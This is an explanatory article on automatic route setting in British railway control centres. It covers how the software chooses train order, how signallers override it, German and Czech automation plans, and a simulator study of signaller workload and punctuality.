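# Automatic route setting in railway control centres: its effects on operator workload, error and oversight

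## What does a signaller do, and what does automation take over?

Automatic route setting (ARS) is software that chooses and sets the paths of trains through a control area, using the timetable and the trains' current positions. Signallers traditionally set these paths by hand, and over much of the British network they still do. Where ARS is running, the signaller monitors it, corrects it and takes over when the service goes wrong. Researchers who study control rooms have long worried about this arrangement, in aircraft as much as on railways, because someone who mostly watches must step in at the hardest moments.

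In *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, Balfe (2010) counted 11 British signalling centres with ARS. The software was about twenty years old by then, but there was little formal research on how well it worked or how signallers worked with it. Balfe studied it from inside Network Rail, which owns and runs Britain's rail infrastructure, over three years and 89 visits to signal boxes.

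### Track, signals and interlocking

A train at speed may need more distance to stop than its driver can see ahead. Railways therefore divide the line into block sections and, under normal rules, let only one train into a section at a time. In the early days, a policeman stood at the entrance to each section and waved a train on once enough time had passed since the last one. He could not tell whether that earlier train had broken down further along, so collisions could still happen.

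Signals now do the policeman's job. On busy British lines a signal has four indications. Red means stop, a single yellow warns that the next signal is red, a double yellow warns that the next is a single yellow, and green means proceed.

Railways usually detect whether a section is empty with a track circuit, in which a small electric current runs through the rails and holds a relay in place. A train's wheels divert the current, the relay drops, and the section shows as occupied in the control room. A signaller in Network Rail's *What's it like to be a signaller?* describes the lights coming on and going out as the train moves along. A power failure also makes the relay drop, so a broken track circuit will nearly always show the section as occupied, even when it is empty.

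Where one track divides into two, movable rails called points steer the train one way or the other. A route is a stretch of track reserved for one train, with its points locked in position and the signal at its entrance cleared. Setting a route means requesting all of this from the equipment at once.

The request goes through the interlocking, the safety system that prevents conflicting routes. In the oldest signal boxes, the interlocking is a set of metal bars attached to the signaller's levers. Pulling one lever moves a bar to block any other lever that would endanger the route. Later versions apply the same logic using relays or software. On a line with track circuits, the interlocking lets a signal clear only if every section of the route is empty, including a safety margin beyond the next stop signal, and it has detected all the points in the correct position.

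### Who decides which train goes first

When trains run on time, the signaller has the straightforward task of setting the routes in the timetable. The task gets harder when two trains need the same piece of track at the same moment, which railway staff call a conflict. Deciding which train goes first is called regulation. Balfe found no standard industry definition of regulation and developed one with operations experts. Their broader definition also includes planning train paths to limit disruption and recover from it.

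When a train that stops at every station reaches a junction just ahead of an express, the signaller must decide which goes first. Sending the stopping train first keeps to the order of arrival but holds the express behind it until there is somewhere to overtake. The signaller therefore considers where the next passing place is, how fast each train runs, how late each already is, and whether the platform ahead is free, and draws on experience of that junction. Blame also matters, because in the British system the party that causes a delay pays compensation for it. Balfe notes that signallers may be inclined to choose the order least likely to be charged to them, whether or not it suits the rest of the network. These choices arise only at junctions and at crossovers, which link parallel tracks.

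Dispatchers (Balfe calls them control staff) look after a much wider area than a signaller, take decisions such as cancelling a train, and manage faults, but they do not set routes. When equipment fails, the signaller or a driver usually notices first and reports it to the dispatchers, who plan a reduced service and send someone to inspect the equipment. The signaller then carries out the plan train by train. However, some research on "train dispatchers" concerns people who do what a British signaller does, and Balfe explains the term that way when discussing that research.

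### One train through a junction

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson break the routing of a train into a few steps and mark which of them a person performs under manual control, under auto-routes and under ARS. An imaginary train, 2J18, can illustrate these steps. British trains carry four-character codes. Here the 2 marks an ordinary passenger train, the J its line of route, and the 18 distinguishes it from others on the same route that day. The train is running along a main line and has to turn off onto a branch, crossing the track on which an express is approaching from the other direction.

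Under manual control at a modern workstation, the screen shows the signaller 2J18's identity and position. The signaller has to notice that the train needs attention, check in the timetable where it is going, check whether it is on time, and look for conflicts, in this case with the express. The signaller then decides whether 2J18 should turn off now or wait, and when to set the route. Setting it too late makes the driver brake unnecessarily at a warning signal, while setting it too early ties up track that the express could have used. The signaller selects the route with a trackerball or keyboard. The interlocking then checks that the route is safe, the points move and the signal clears. Once the train has passed, the equipment releases the route automatically.

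An auto-route is a much simpler device than ARS. The signaller switches it on for one fixed path, and every train that arrives at the start of that path gets the same route until the signaller cancels it. If most trains at this junction go straight on, an auto-route along the main line saves a great deal of clicking. The equipment detects each arrival, times the route and sets it, but the signaller still has to check the train's destination, timing and conflicts. 2J18 turns off at this junction, so if the auto-route stays on, the train will continue safely but down the wrong line. To prevent this, the signaller has to notice in time that 2J18 turns off, cancel the auto-route and set the other path by hand.

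ARS takes over every step on the list. The software reads the train's code, looks up its path in the timetable, compares it with the other trains in the area, works out which order should cause the least delay and requests the route. The signaller does not need to touch anything and sees the route appear on the screen.

The list covers only the routing of trains. Signallers also talk to drivers, station staff, maintenance crews, level-crossing staff and one another. They keep trains away from people working on the track, deal with failures, and route by hand any train that has no usable timetable in the database. Balfe found relatively little automatic support for this communication, which tends to increase when the timetable stops being a good guide.

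### From levers to software

Machines took over parts of the signaller's work in stages. In lever frames, which date from the 1800s, each lever connects directly to a signal or a set of points, so the signaller decides what to move and moves it by hand. Signallers in neighbouring boxes use coded bell signals to pass trains to one another. Push-button panels followed in the 1950s. The signaller presses one button where the route begins and another where it ends, and motors then set the route. Together with track circuits, which removed the need to see the train, the panels let one person control a far larger area. Network Rail still has a mixture of manual levers and computer-based systems, and signallers in the lower grades often work the levers alone.

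Route setting from a timetable is older than the computers that now do it. London Underground installed its first programme machines at Kennington in January 1958, according to *LUL Programme Machine*. Robert Dell, the signal engineer who devised them, explained the reasoning that October in *Automatic Junction Working and Route Setting by Programme* (Dell, 1958). He pointed out that automatic points were already in use at the ends of lines, and that some junctions ran on a "first come, first served" rule. Under that rule, a train that was very slightly late at a converging junction lost its place, and the whole service drifted out of order.

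Dell stored the timetable on a roll of plastic film eight inches wide, with one row of punched holes for each train. Electrical feelers read the row and closed the contacts for the right route. A full-length roll of about 40 feet could hold rows for 1,200 trains. If the next train on the roll had not arrived and another was already waiting, the circuits let the waiting train through after a set delay and recorded that it had gone out of turn. They could store this record for up to five trains.

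One man in a central supervision room was still in charge. He had an illuminated diagram of the line, alarms for late or wrongly described trains, and a switch that put each machine on its programme, on "first come, first served" or on push-button control. When the destination sent ahead with a train disagreed with the roll, an alarm sounded, and the supervisor had a minute to press a button that made the machine follow the roll. Otherwise, it followed the destination sent with the train. This is an early case of what engineers now call supervisory control, in which a machine does the routine work and a person sets its aims, watches it and handles the exceptions.

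British main lines got their version three decades later. In the 1980s signallers' controls moved from push-button panels to computer screens, and ARS was added to the new screen-based control centres. Bickell, in *Automation in railway control*, dates this to 1989, and Balfe places the first installation at Liverpool Street in London. ARS compares the trains actually present and weighs their delays, using rules that vary by location, whereas the punched roll could depart from its sequence only in ways that Dell had wired in beforehand.

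### How much of the job is automatic?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide any control task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. Their reason is that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The four stages describe such systems more precisely than a single scale from manual to automatic. Information acquisition is gathering data, such as where 2J18 is. Information analysis is using the data to work out what is happening or about to happen, for instance that 2J18 and the express will meet. The last two stages are choosing what to do and doing it.

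Balfe and colleagues adapted this scheme to signalling as the Rail Automation Model. The original scheme had merged the four stages into two scales, which lost part of its advantage, so they wrote a separate scale for each stage. Every scale has five levels: none, low, medium, high and full. On the decision scale, the person makes all the decisions at the "none" level, and the computer helps to keep them safe at the low level. At the medium level, the computer uses basic rules to choose between competing trains. It makes complex choices under normal circumstances at the high level, and under all conditions at the full level.

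| Stage | Manual control | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: the screen shows most of what the signaller needs | High | High |
| Information analysis | None | Recognises that a train has arrived, nothing more | Compares the positions and delays of trains |
| Decision | Low: the interlocking blocks unsafe choices | Low | Considerably higher: chooses between competing trains |
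| Action | Low: the signaller selects each route, motors move the points | Medium: sets any route that needs no decision | Sets almost all routes |

Auto-routes differ from manual control mainly in the last stage, so they take over the hand movements and leave nearly all the thinking to the signaller. The large increase in automation with ARS is in the middle two stages. "Manual" is a relative term here, because the signaller in the left-hand column already has automatic train detection, motorised points and an interlocking. An experiment comparing these three conditions therefore starts from a level of automation well above that of a lever frame.

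The scale for actions also needs some caution. An earlier version of the model, in Balfe's thesis, counted communications as part of the action stage and gave a control centre with ARS no higher a score for action than a push-button panel. The later version leaves communications out. Neither choice is wrong, but leaving them out makes the signaller's remaining work look smaller than it is.

Such a model describes the equipment. Two further terms describe the operator, and the first is workload, the physical and mental demand of the task as the operator experiences it. Pulling a heavy lever adds to workload, and so does working out whether an express will reach a junction before a stopping train clears it. Monitoring software that works this out can also add to workload, so more automation does not necessarily reduce it, although Balfe and colleagues found lower workload ratings with more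 automation in a simulator.

Situation awareness means knowing the present state of the system, what it means and what will happen next. A signaller who has it knows that train 2J18 is on the main line, is four minutes late and will now meet the express. Situation awareness is harder to study than workload. Balfe and colleagues left it out of their simulator paper, mainly because they had no validated tool for measuring it in signallers.

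### Why a wrong decision usually ends in a delay

ARS can only request a route, as a signaller does, and the same interlocking checks the request before any points move or any signal clears. If ARS sends 2J18 across at the wrong moment, the interlocking holds the express at a red signal until the junction is free. If ARS requests a route that conflicts with one already set, the interlocking does not set it. A bad choice can put trains in the wrong order or on the wrong line, but each train still runs on track that the interlocking has reserved for it.

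Dell built the same separation into the 1958 machines. The interlocking carried all the safeguards, and the circuits that chose the routes were of a "non-safety type", with telephone relays and thin wire. Dell saw a grave risk that someone would mix the two up by accident, so wanted a physical gap between them. The separation is still useful today because it lets engineers make the route-choosing part complicated, or cheap, without having to prove that it will never be wrong.

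Delays still matter. Under the rules Balfe describes, compensation was due once a regional train was more than five minutes late or a long-distance train more than ten. A poor decision at a busy junction can also hold up many trains behind the first.

The interlocking's protection has limits. An error in its design data can let a signal clear when it should not. People working on the line depend largely on the signaller to keep trains away. The signaller often does this with a reminder, a block placed on a signal that stops both the signaller and ARS from setting a route there. When a track circuit fails and shows an empty section as occupied, the interlocking blocks every route through it. Trains then pass at very low speed with the signaller's spoken permission, and their safety depends on the signaller and the driver.

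## How does automatic route setting decide?

British ARS checks every ten seconds which trains need a route, and settles a conflict only when one of the trains involved needs the track. It does not plan the hour ahead. Balfe worked this out from visits to signal boxes, company standards and the manufacturer's guidance, and drew a model of the process. Network Rail lacked the knowledge to confirm the model, so Balfe took it to the engineers who had designed ARS.

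### From timetable to route request

Each day, ARS downloads the timetable for its area from a central database. Codes in the timetable give every train's path and timings. When 2J18, the train from the earlier example, enters the area and occupies a track circuit, ARS reads the train's code and lists all the routes the train will need on its way through. It then compares this list with the lists for the other trains in the area to find possible conflicts. Two trains can conflict by using the same track in the same direction, by using it in opposite directions, or by crossing each other's path. ARS leaves trains with no possible conflict out of its later decisions about 2J18.

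From then on, 2J18 is in the ten-second cycle. ARS tries to keep two green signals ahead of every train. If 2J18 already has them, nothing happens until the next check. If it needs another route, the software goes through these steps:

1. It compares 2J18 with each possibly conflicting train, one pair at a time, and calculates a weighted delay for each order.
2. If 2J18 comes out best in every pair, it checks that the route is available.
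3. If the route is available, it sends the request to the interlocking.

If 2J18 loses any of the comparisons, or the route is unavailable, ARS makes no request and starts again ten seconds later. When ARS does make a request, it imitates the clicks a signaller would make on the screen, according to Open Rail Data Wiki's *Route setting*.

A weighted delay is a delay in minutes multiplied by a weight for its importance. Balfe lists the train's class and priority, current delay and predicted progress among the factors in the calculation, but gives no formula. Engineers set the values in complex tables, separately for each location on each workstation, so every workstation needs its own version of ARS.

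Railway engineers have disagreed about how sophisticated ARS is. Modern Railways' *Meanwhile, should we rename ARS?* describes a 2013 dispute in the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, which began when a past president wrote that ARS could set routes according to the timetable but do little more. Engineers who had developed ARS at British Rail's research division wrote in to object. Balfe's model supports them because it includes a comparison of delays, which a program that only followed the timetable would not need. But Balfe also interviewed a signaller at a centre where ARS did only follow the timetable, because there had been no money to program it for the junctions.

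### A constructed example: the stopping train and the express

Suppose a stopping train, B, reaches a junction at 10:05, and an express, A, reaches it from another line at 10:06. Both then continue along the same track, where they must run at least two minutes apart. These numbers are invented, and a real installation uses more factors.

If B goes first, it passes on time at 10:05. A waits until 10:07, a delay of one minute, and then loses another five minutes stuck behind B, for a total of six. If A goes first, it passes on time at 10:06 and B waits until 10:08, a delay of three minutes.

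| Order | Delay to A | Delay to B | Total with equal weights | Total if B's delay counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B first | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, ARS sends A first, because three is less than six. If B's delay counts triple, it sends B first, because six is less than nine. The two orders tie when a minute of B's delay counts twice as much as a minute of A's. The trains and the junction are the same in the last two columns, and the order changes only because of a weight that an engineer entered in a table, possibly many years earlier.

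The decision can take several checks. Suppose B needs its next route at 10:03. With equal weights, the comparison favours A, so ARS does not request a route for B. Ten seconds later, it repeats the calculation and gets the same result. When A is close enough to need its own route, the comparison still favours A, and A gets its route. B gets its route once A is out of the way.

The main screens show the signaller only that train B has no route. They can't show a decision to send train A first, because ARS doesn't store one and works out the order afresh each time. The signaller can query a train and may see on a separate screen that another train has priority, but this answer can change at the next check.

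Comparing trains in pairs also leaves some delays out of the total. Suppose a third train, C, follows B onto a branch further on, and will lose four minutes if B is three minutes late. Sending A first now causes seven minutes of delay in total, while sending B first still causes six. But C never conflicts with A, so according to Balfe's description, ARS ignores C when it compares A with B, and still sends A first. One signaller complained to Balfe that ARS "can't think about three or four trains".

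### What the data leave out

ARS can only add up delays it has data for. Suppose B has to turn round at the end of its journey and run back as another service, with no time to spare. If A goes first at the junction, B starts its return trip late, misses its slot on a stretch of single track and loses eight minutes there. Sending A first therefore causes 11 minutes of delay, so B should go first. But if the data contain no link between B and its next duty, ARS sends A first. The arithmetic is correct, so someone checking the software would find nothing wrong. A signaller who has worked that junction for years may well know about the tight turnround.

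Balfe's interviews revealed gaps of this kind. One signaller wanted ARS to have information about speed restrictions. Another gap concerns trains that cannot move. If A breaks down just short of the junction, ARS can keep holding B back for it. Signallers call the system "deaf and dumb" because it receives no information from phone calls about such problems and does not show which train is causing the hold-up. In one recording Balfe analysed, a signaller takes a stuck train out of ARS because other trains are waiting for it.

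The railway's goals can also change after the engineers have set the weights. Under a performance measure introduced after ARS, a train had to reach its destination less than five minutes late to avoid a penalty. Suppose A is already ten minutes late when it reaches the junction and B is two minutes late. Sending A first makes B five minutes late, so both trains miss the target. Sending B first delays A further, but A has already missed the target and B can still meet it. A signaller working to the measure would therefore send B first, whereas ARS, with equal weights, would send A. Which choice is right depends on whether the measure is a good one, but the signaller's managers will judge the results by it.

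Many problems start with the timetable. If even one code is missing, ARS does not recognise the train and the signaller has to route it by hand. Planners can leave codes out for areas without ARS, because signallers there easily fill the gaps. One experienced planner told Balfe that entering them all was a considerable extra burden. Planners also rarely rewrote the timetable around engineering work, and one of the recordings shows a train whose timetable took it through a section closed for engineers. Shunting, such as moving a train a short distance to another platform, is usually not in the timetable. Some signal boxes got round this by giving each common shunting move its own train code and a permanent timetable entry.

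Signallers could report poor weights, but changing them required extensive testing and was expensive, so most corrections waited for a periodic upgrade. Balfe thought these programming problems might be the most disruptive for signallers, and attributed them to the designers' attempt to make ARS as intelligent as possible. The interviews date from 2010 or earlier, and suppliers have since released newer versions. Keeping thousands of local values up to date will probably remain difficult wherever software makes decisions this way.

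### How a signaller overrules ARS

Suppose the signaller at the junction wants B to go first. The most direct way is to set B's route by hand before ARS requests one for A. When ARS next checks A, A's route is unavailable, so the train waits. The signaller can also take A out of ARS. A's code on the screen then turns from blue to pink, and the signaller sets all its routes by hand until returning it to ARS.

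Another way is to place a reminder on the signal that A is approaching, which blocks ARS there for every train, not just A. Signallers often use reminders to steer ARS because they are quick to apply, though not always quick enough. In one recording, a signaller applies two reminders, then finds that ARS has just set the route.

For larger problems, the signaller can switch off ARS in a sub-area, which is one part of a workstation, with a single click. The signaller then has to route every train in that sub-area, while ARS continues elsewhere. This is sensible when equipment has failed at one junction, but it can add a lot of work at a busy workstation.

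With these controls, the signaller can send B before A only by blocking A's move or setting B's route before ARS acts. None of them lets the signaller instruct ARS to change the order and otherwise carry on as normal.

If a train has no usable timetable, the signaller can give it a special timing pattern, which is a ready-made path across the workstation. The signaller types in the train's code and the pattern's name, the code turns brown, and ARS sets the routes. ARS also gives the train priority over all other traffic. This can be a problem because the trains that most often need a pattern are freight trains, which are seldom the most urgent.

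A contingency plan applies a ready-made diversion to every train crossing an area, for instance when a line is blocked. Balfe found no signaller who seemed to have used one, because the plans were too rigid to match a real disruption. Staff in signal boxes with ARS can also edit the timetable for their own area, but one signaller said that in practice this was "not really anyone's job".

### When the order comes from a separate plan

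Newer traffic management systems deal with conflicts outside the route-setting software, by looking for them over a wider area and revising the timetable to avoid them. A simpler program can then set routes from the latest timetable without comparing delays itself. Modern Railways described a plan of this kind for Three Bridges, the control centre for the Thameslink line through central London, where up to 24 trains an hour run each way.

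The traffic management system could not change anything due to happen in the next five minutes. Trains from London Bridge, four minutes away, and Elephant & Castle, three minutes away, join the same line at Blackfriars Junction. If a train stood too long at Elephant & Castle, somebody had to decide within about three minutes whether to let the next London Bridge train go ahead of it. The software could detect the problem but could not send a revised plan in time, so the signaller had to notice the long stop and change the order by hand.

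ARS has no such window, because it makes its choice when the train needs the route. For that reason, Modern Railways favoured combining ARS with traffic management, as the supplier Resonate had done at Swindon. There, traffic management revises the plan and an enhanced version of ARS handles small, late deviations. The article relies heavily on suppliers and supporters of ARS, but its timing argument depends only on the running times at Blackfriars and the five-minute rule.

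### Germany's Autopilot for Interlockings

Germany's electronic interlockings also have a program that sets routes, so signallers do not have to click for each one. The program needs a route control plan for each train, which signallers type in. The plan gives the train's number and the day, and lists its routes in order. For each route, it can also include a departure time, a waiting time, the train's speed and up to two other trains that take priority. The program uses the speed to work out when to request the route. The plan can therefore specify in advance which train goes first, whereas British ARS calculates this as the trains approach.

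Signallers spend a lot of time typing in the plans. They enter the annual timetable and then update it during the year for building work, closures and changes to trains. On the day, a dispatcher may decide that one train should overtake another or skip a stop. The dispatcher and the signaller agree the change by telephone, and staff enter it separately in the dispatching system and at the interlocking. When time is short, they often update only the interlocking. Passenger information comes from the dispatching system, so it can then be out of date.

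DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's rail network, wants to replace this manual entry with software it calls the Autopilot for Interlockings. *Autopilot für Stellwerke* (Wühr, Schön and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with two parts, a generator that writes the plans and a validator that checks them.

The generator first receives a train's timetable from the dispatching system 72 hours before the train runs. The timetable describes the train's path from the boundary of one station area to the next, but routes run from signal to signal. The generator therefore works out which routes make up the path, checks whether the train can use each one, and adds the times and speeds. If a route is unsuitable, the generator marks it as one the routing program must not set, and the signaller has to deal with it. Whenever the dispatching system sends a changed timetable, the generator writes a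 new plan.

These checks are currently the signaller's responsibility. While entering a plan, the signaller also makes sure that the train is not too wide, too high or too heavy for the track, which the interlocking does not check. In the new design, the validator, which engineers would build as a safety system, repeats the generator's checks. If it finds an unsuitable route that the generator has not marked, it rejects the whole plan and deletes any older plan for that train. The signaller must then route the train by hand until a valid plan arrives. Shortly before each journey, the validator also checks that the plan matches the latest timetable and track data.

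Some of the checks are simple rules. One is that a train with electric traction may only use a line with overhead wires:

electric traction ⇒ overhead wires

The data may not show whether a particular line has wires, so the designers use a logic with three values: true, false and unknown. The rule is then unknown for an electric train on that line but true for a diesel train, because only electric trains need wires. Other rules are much harder to automate. Unusual vehicles may use some lines only with a special order, which the software may have to find in free text that people word differently. Some facts, such as whether a track is suitable for freight trains, are not yet in any machine-readable record.

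Wühr and colleagues argue that DB InfraGO cannot simply apply the safety requirements for the signaller's check to software. The existing system has no numerical safety targets because it is older than the current procedures for assessing risk. The law also treats a person's action and a technical system differently. Finally, nobody can tell how much the signaller's training and local knowledge contribute to safety beyond the written check, so some of that protection could disappear when software takes over. They therefore call for a new safety assessment.

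DB InfraGO expects automation to save the most labour on same-day changes and the least on entry of the annual timetable. Staff would enter each change once, in the dispatching system, and most of the telephone calls would become unnecessary. The company also expects that one signaller could cover a larger area without a higher workload, which would reduce delays when a signal box is short of staff. As of July 2025, it had not yet quantified these benefits in detail. The workload claim is particularly uncertain, since Wühr and colleagues had listed workload among the open questions.

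The company's other argument concerns the AI-based traffic management system it is developing, which will produce new dispatching decisions at very short intervals. *Autopilot for Interlockings* (Digitale Schiene Deutschland, 2025) argues that people could no longer enter all of these decisions by hand. This seems right if the decisions do come that often, since even today an overloaded signaller limits how many changes a dispatcher can make. But faster entry also gives the signaller less chance to spot an unsuitable plan, so the case for the Autopilot depends on how good the validator is.

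In the latest public update, from August 2025, Digitale Schiene Deutschland reported that a pilot was "currently being planned and set up", so the Autopilot's benefits are still only expected.

### Which commands can software take over?

Setting a route is only one of the commands a signaller gives. *Intelligent Decision-Making on the Use of Support Commands in Automatic Route Setting* (2026), a Czech study, sorts these commands into three classes by whether software could give them safely and with the data available.

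**Commands that can be automated now** include setting routes according to the timetable, renumbering trains, and sending a late train to a different platform. They need little computing power or data, and the interlocking or another safety system catches any dangerous ones. Much of this work is already automatic, although Czech signallers still set more than half of train routes by hand.

Commands in the **automatable later** class are also safe, but the software would need better and more current data. Most concern shunting, such as moving a locomotive to the other end of its train or taking a train to the depot. The class also includes sending a train onto an occupied track to couple with another, and cancelling a route already set for one train because another will arrive sooner. Balfe's model of British ARS has no step for cancelling a route in this way, so once ARS has set a route,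 changing the order of the trains is up to the signaller.

**Left to people.** In this class, the person giving the command carries at least part of the responsibility for safety, and no technical system would catch a mistake. For example, a signaller may give a train spoken permission to pass through a section where the track circuit has failed. The signaller may have to decide from incomplete reports, and uses experience to judge them.

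The researchers examined records from 62 Czech stations to find out what to automate next. Train routes made up 53 per cent of all commands. The researchers then scored 14 commands, none of them generally automatic, against seven criteria, including how often signallers use them, how long they take and how much data they need. Railway staff and others had rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 10 in a questionnaire. The researchers scaled each command's result on every criterion, multiplied it by the criterion's weight and added up the products.

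Moving individual points scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. Software could move the points for the next train as soon as the previous train's route releases them, which would save time when setting the next route. Closing level crossings in advance came second, at 0.63, and some installations already do this automatically. Shunting routes came eighth, even though signallers used them more often than any of the other 13 commands. The researchers judged that software could handle only a tenth of them, and gave them no credit for increasing line capacity.

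The ranking depends partly on how the researchers scored each criterion. Capacity had the largest weight but only two possible scores, yes or no, so a command that helps slightly scores the same on it as one that helps a lot. The ranking is more useful as a list of candidates than as a measure of how much time each would save.

Some safety-critical commands may also be automated eventually. The study's introduction describes full automation of these commands as unlikely ever to happen, mainly for legal and ethical reasons. Its conclusion is more open, suggesting that software could at least advise people during emergencies, and might one day take over some of these commands if it made fewer mistakes than stressed or overworked staff. That would require new laws on who is responsible for the software's mistakes.

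## Does automatic route setting reduce workload?

ARS saves the signaller from setting most routes by hand, but someone has to watch the software. In a simulator experiment, signallers still reported less workload with ARS than without it, both in normal running and after a platform closed, although ARS helped them less after the closure. The signallers whom Balfe interviewed at work mostly agreed about normal running, but several said ARS made disruption harder to manage. Phone calls, which the experiment largely left out, probably explain part of this difference, and the size of the areas that signallers with ARS now control may explain another part.

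### Six signallers and a closed platform

Balfe and colleagues published the experiment in 2015. An earlier account in Balfe's thesis gives more detail on the method. Six signallers took part, all men from the Liverpool Street control centre with at least five years' experience there. The researchers could not recruit more because the centre was short of staff and some signallers disliked the idea of wearing a helmet with an eye tracker.

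The signallers used the centre's training simulator, which works like a real workstation and has the same number of screens and the same trackerball and keyboard. The researchers chose the Stratford workstation because it was the most complex in the centre. Each signaller worked through the same half-hour of the evening peak three times, once with ARS, once with auto-routes and once under manual control. Two signallers began with each condition, so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one condition.

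Trains ran normally for the first 15 minutes. A researcher then announced that a platform at Stratford had closed, and for the next 15 minutes the signaller had to send trains around it and deal with the resulting delays.

Another researcher asked the signaller every two minutes to rate their workload on the Integrated Workload Scale (IWS), a nine-point scale made for signallers on which a higher score means more workload. The scale's designers spaced its steps so that they can be treated as equal, which makes it reasonable to average the ratings. At the end of the half-hour, the simulator scored performance against the timetable as a percentage, based on the minutes of delay the signaller had caused and recovered.

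| | ARS | Auto-routes | Manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IWS rating before the closure | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Mean IWS rating after the closure | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |
| Mean performance score (per cent) | 84.8 | 81.8 | 75.2 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 1.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The 5.52 rating for manual control is probably a misprint. Balfe and colleagues report a rise of 1.22 points, which would bring the rating to 5.62, and the thesis lists it as 5.63.

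### Workload before and after the closure

Average ratings were lowest with ARS and highest under manual control throughout the half-hour. With auto-routes, ratings started high while signallers set up the auto-routes, then settled. After the closure, ratings rose in all three conditions, but most with ARS.

The ARS ratings roughly doubled, from 1.77 to 3.69. Balfe and colleagues describe this as a rise of over 200 per cent, but 3.69 is 208 per cent of 1.77, so the rise was about 108 per cent. Percentages do not suit this scale well because it starts at one rather than zero, so it is safer to say that workload rose by 1.92 points.

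The rise was steepest just after the announcement, when the signallers were placing reminders around the closed platform to stop ARS sending trains there. They then had to route the affected trains by hand. Under manual control they were already setting every route, so the closure changed their work less. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers with ARS also needed mental effort to catch up with what the trains were doing. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure situation awareness well enough to test it.

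Before the closure, workload ratings with ARS were 2.63 points lower than under manual control and 1.54 points lower than with auto-routes. After the closure, these gaps narrowed to just under two points and 0.68 points. ARS therefore lost more than half of its advantage over auto-routes when the signallers became busier, though it was never the most demanding way to work.

### Is the saving physical or mental?

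Much of the saving was in hand movements. Under manual control, the signallers set an average of 254 routes in the half-hour, or one every seven seconds. With ARS they set 31. They spent about 43 per cent of their time using the trackerball under manual control, 21 per cent with auto-routes and 12 per cent with ARS.

The ratings must also reflect some mental work. After the platform closed, signallers setting routes manually used the trackerball no more than before, but their workload ratings rose by more than a point. The extra demand presumably came from working out where to send the trains.

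It is harder to say whether ARS reduced this mental work. In the thesis, Balfe thought ARS mainly saved the signallers from setting routes by hand. Normal running in the experiment needed no complex decisions, and after the closure the signallers stopped ARS from making decisions near the platform. The later paper, however, concludes that ARS reduced both physical and mental workload.

It seems safer to rely on the thesis here. Automatic route setting reduced clicking and decision-making at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Separating them would require another condition, in which the software chose each route but the signaller still had to click on it.

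### Performance

The average punctuality score was 84.8 per cent with ARS, 81.8 per cent with auto-routes and 75.2 per cent with manual control. Both forms of automation scored significantly higher than manual control, but the difference between ARS and auto-routes was not statistically significant.

One reason is that there were only six signallers, and their auto-route scores varied a lot. Two of them did better with auto-routes than with ARS. With so few people, a real advantage of three points could easily go undetected, so the result does not show that the two systems perform equally well.

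Another possible reason is that signallers under manual control may have lost time simply because they had so many routes to set. Auto-routes already remove much of that work. If slow manual route setting caused most of the delay, and experienced signallers make good decisions, then software that also makes the decisions has little left to improve. Balfe and colleagues concluded that the advantages of ARS over auto-routes were smaller than its extra cost and complexity might suggest. The auto-routes result is more impressive because Stratford was the centre's most complex workstation, where such a simple device should have been less effective.

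ARS had a clearer advantage in consistency. The standard deviation of scores was 1.9 with ARS, compared with 5.0 with auto-routes and 4.0 under manual control. Balfe and colleagues suggest this is because ARS keeps routing trains in parts of the area the signaller is not looking at. Because a railway has to run with whoever is on shift, reliably good results may matter more than a slightly higher average.

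The simulator gave only one score for each half-hour, so nobody can tell how much of ARS's advantage came before the platform closed and how much after.

### Clumsy automation

Clumsy automation is automation that reduces workload when operators have little to do and adds to it when they are busy. The term comes from aviation research. A typical example is a flight computer that saves pilots effort during the cruise but needs reprogramming on the approach to landing, when they are busiest.

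Balfe's thesis and a 2015 paper by Balfe and colleagues use the same ratings but differ on whether ARS is clumsy automation. The thesis says that the experiment does not justify calling ARS clumsy, because workload with ARS stayed the lowest even after the closure. The paper says that the sharp increase in workload is characteristic of clumsy automation.

By the usual definition, a clumsy system would have made the signallers busier after the closure than they were without it. ARS did not, so the thesis is right. The paper's weaker point also holds, because ARS helped less once the signallers had more to do. This matters for staffing, because a manager who measures the benefit of ARS on a quiet day will overestimate how much it helps on a busy one.

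### What signallers said about their own work

Before the experiment, Balfe had interviewed ten signallers who used ARS and studied older recordings of others. Most felt that ARS made the job easier. One said that a single person probably could not manage the area without it during the busiest part of the peak. Another, who had only four trains on the screen, could not see the point of it.

The signallers were less positive about ARS during disruption. One described having to put reminders everywhere to stop ARS, and then override them to let trains through, which took as much work as doing everything manually. Another said that ARS made the job far easier on most days and far harder when something went wrong. Several also distinguished between physical and mental effort, and one said of ARS, "it's lowered the physical; it's not lowered the mental".

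Balfe later divided a signaller's workload into four parts: setting routes, remembering where each train should go and which platform it needs, communication, and regulation. ARS probably reduces the first two and hardly affects communication. It may add to the work of regulation, because the signaller also has to think about what ARS will do.

Interviews like these can't show how large the effects are. The signallers were also comparing ARS with their memories of older signal boxes, where they often controlled a smaller area. Balfe thought mental workload had probably increased, but could not tell how much of the increase came from ARS rather than from the larger areas.

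### What the experiment left out

The experiment avoids that problem by keeping the area the same in all three conditions. But the disruption it used was much milder than many real ones. In a first trial run, the researchers closed a line to the neighbouring workstation, and workload hardly rose. They spent another day testing the effect of closing a platform at Stratford, at different times in the peak and with extra trains. The version they chose still raised workload less than they had wanted, and some of the six signallers showed no increase.

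The main reason was the lack of phone calls. When a real platform closes, drivers, station staff and dispatchers all want to know what is happening. The researchers kept such calls to a minimum because they wanted to study how signallers work with the automation, and because it would have raised an ethical problem if a signaller had broken a safety rule during a simulated call. Balfe came to think that disruption might have been so hard for the signallers in the interviews because they had to deal with calls and ARS at the same time. If so, the experiment largely left out the cause of their difficulty.

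The signallers were also never close to their limit. Even under manual control after the closure, the average rating was below six out of nine, and they still had short periods with nothing to do. The experiment therefore gives little idea of what happens when a signaller can barely keep up. It also ended 15 minutes after the closure, whereas delays from a real incident can keep spreading for hours.

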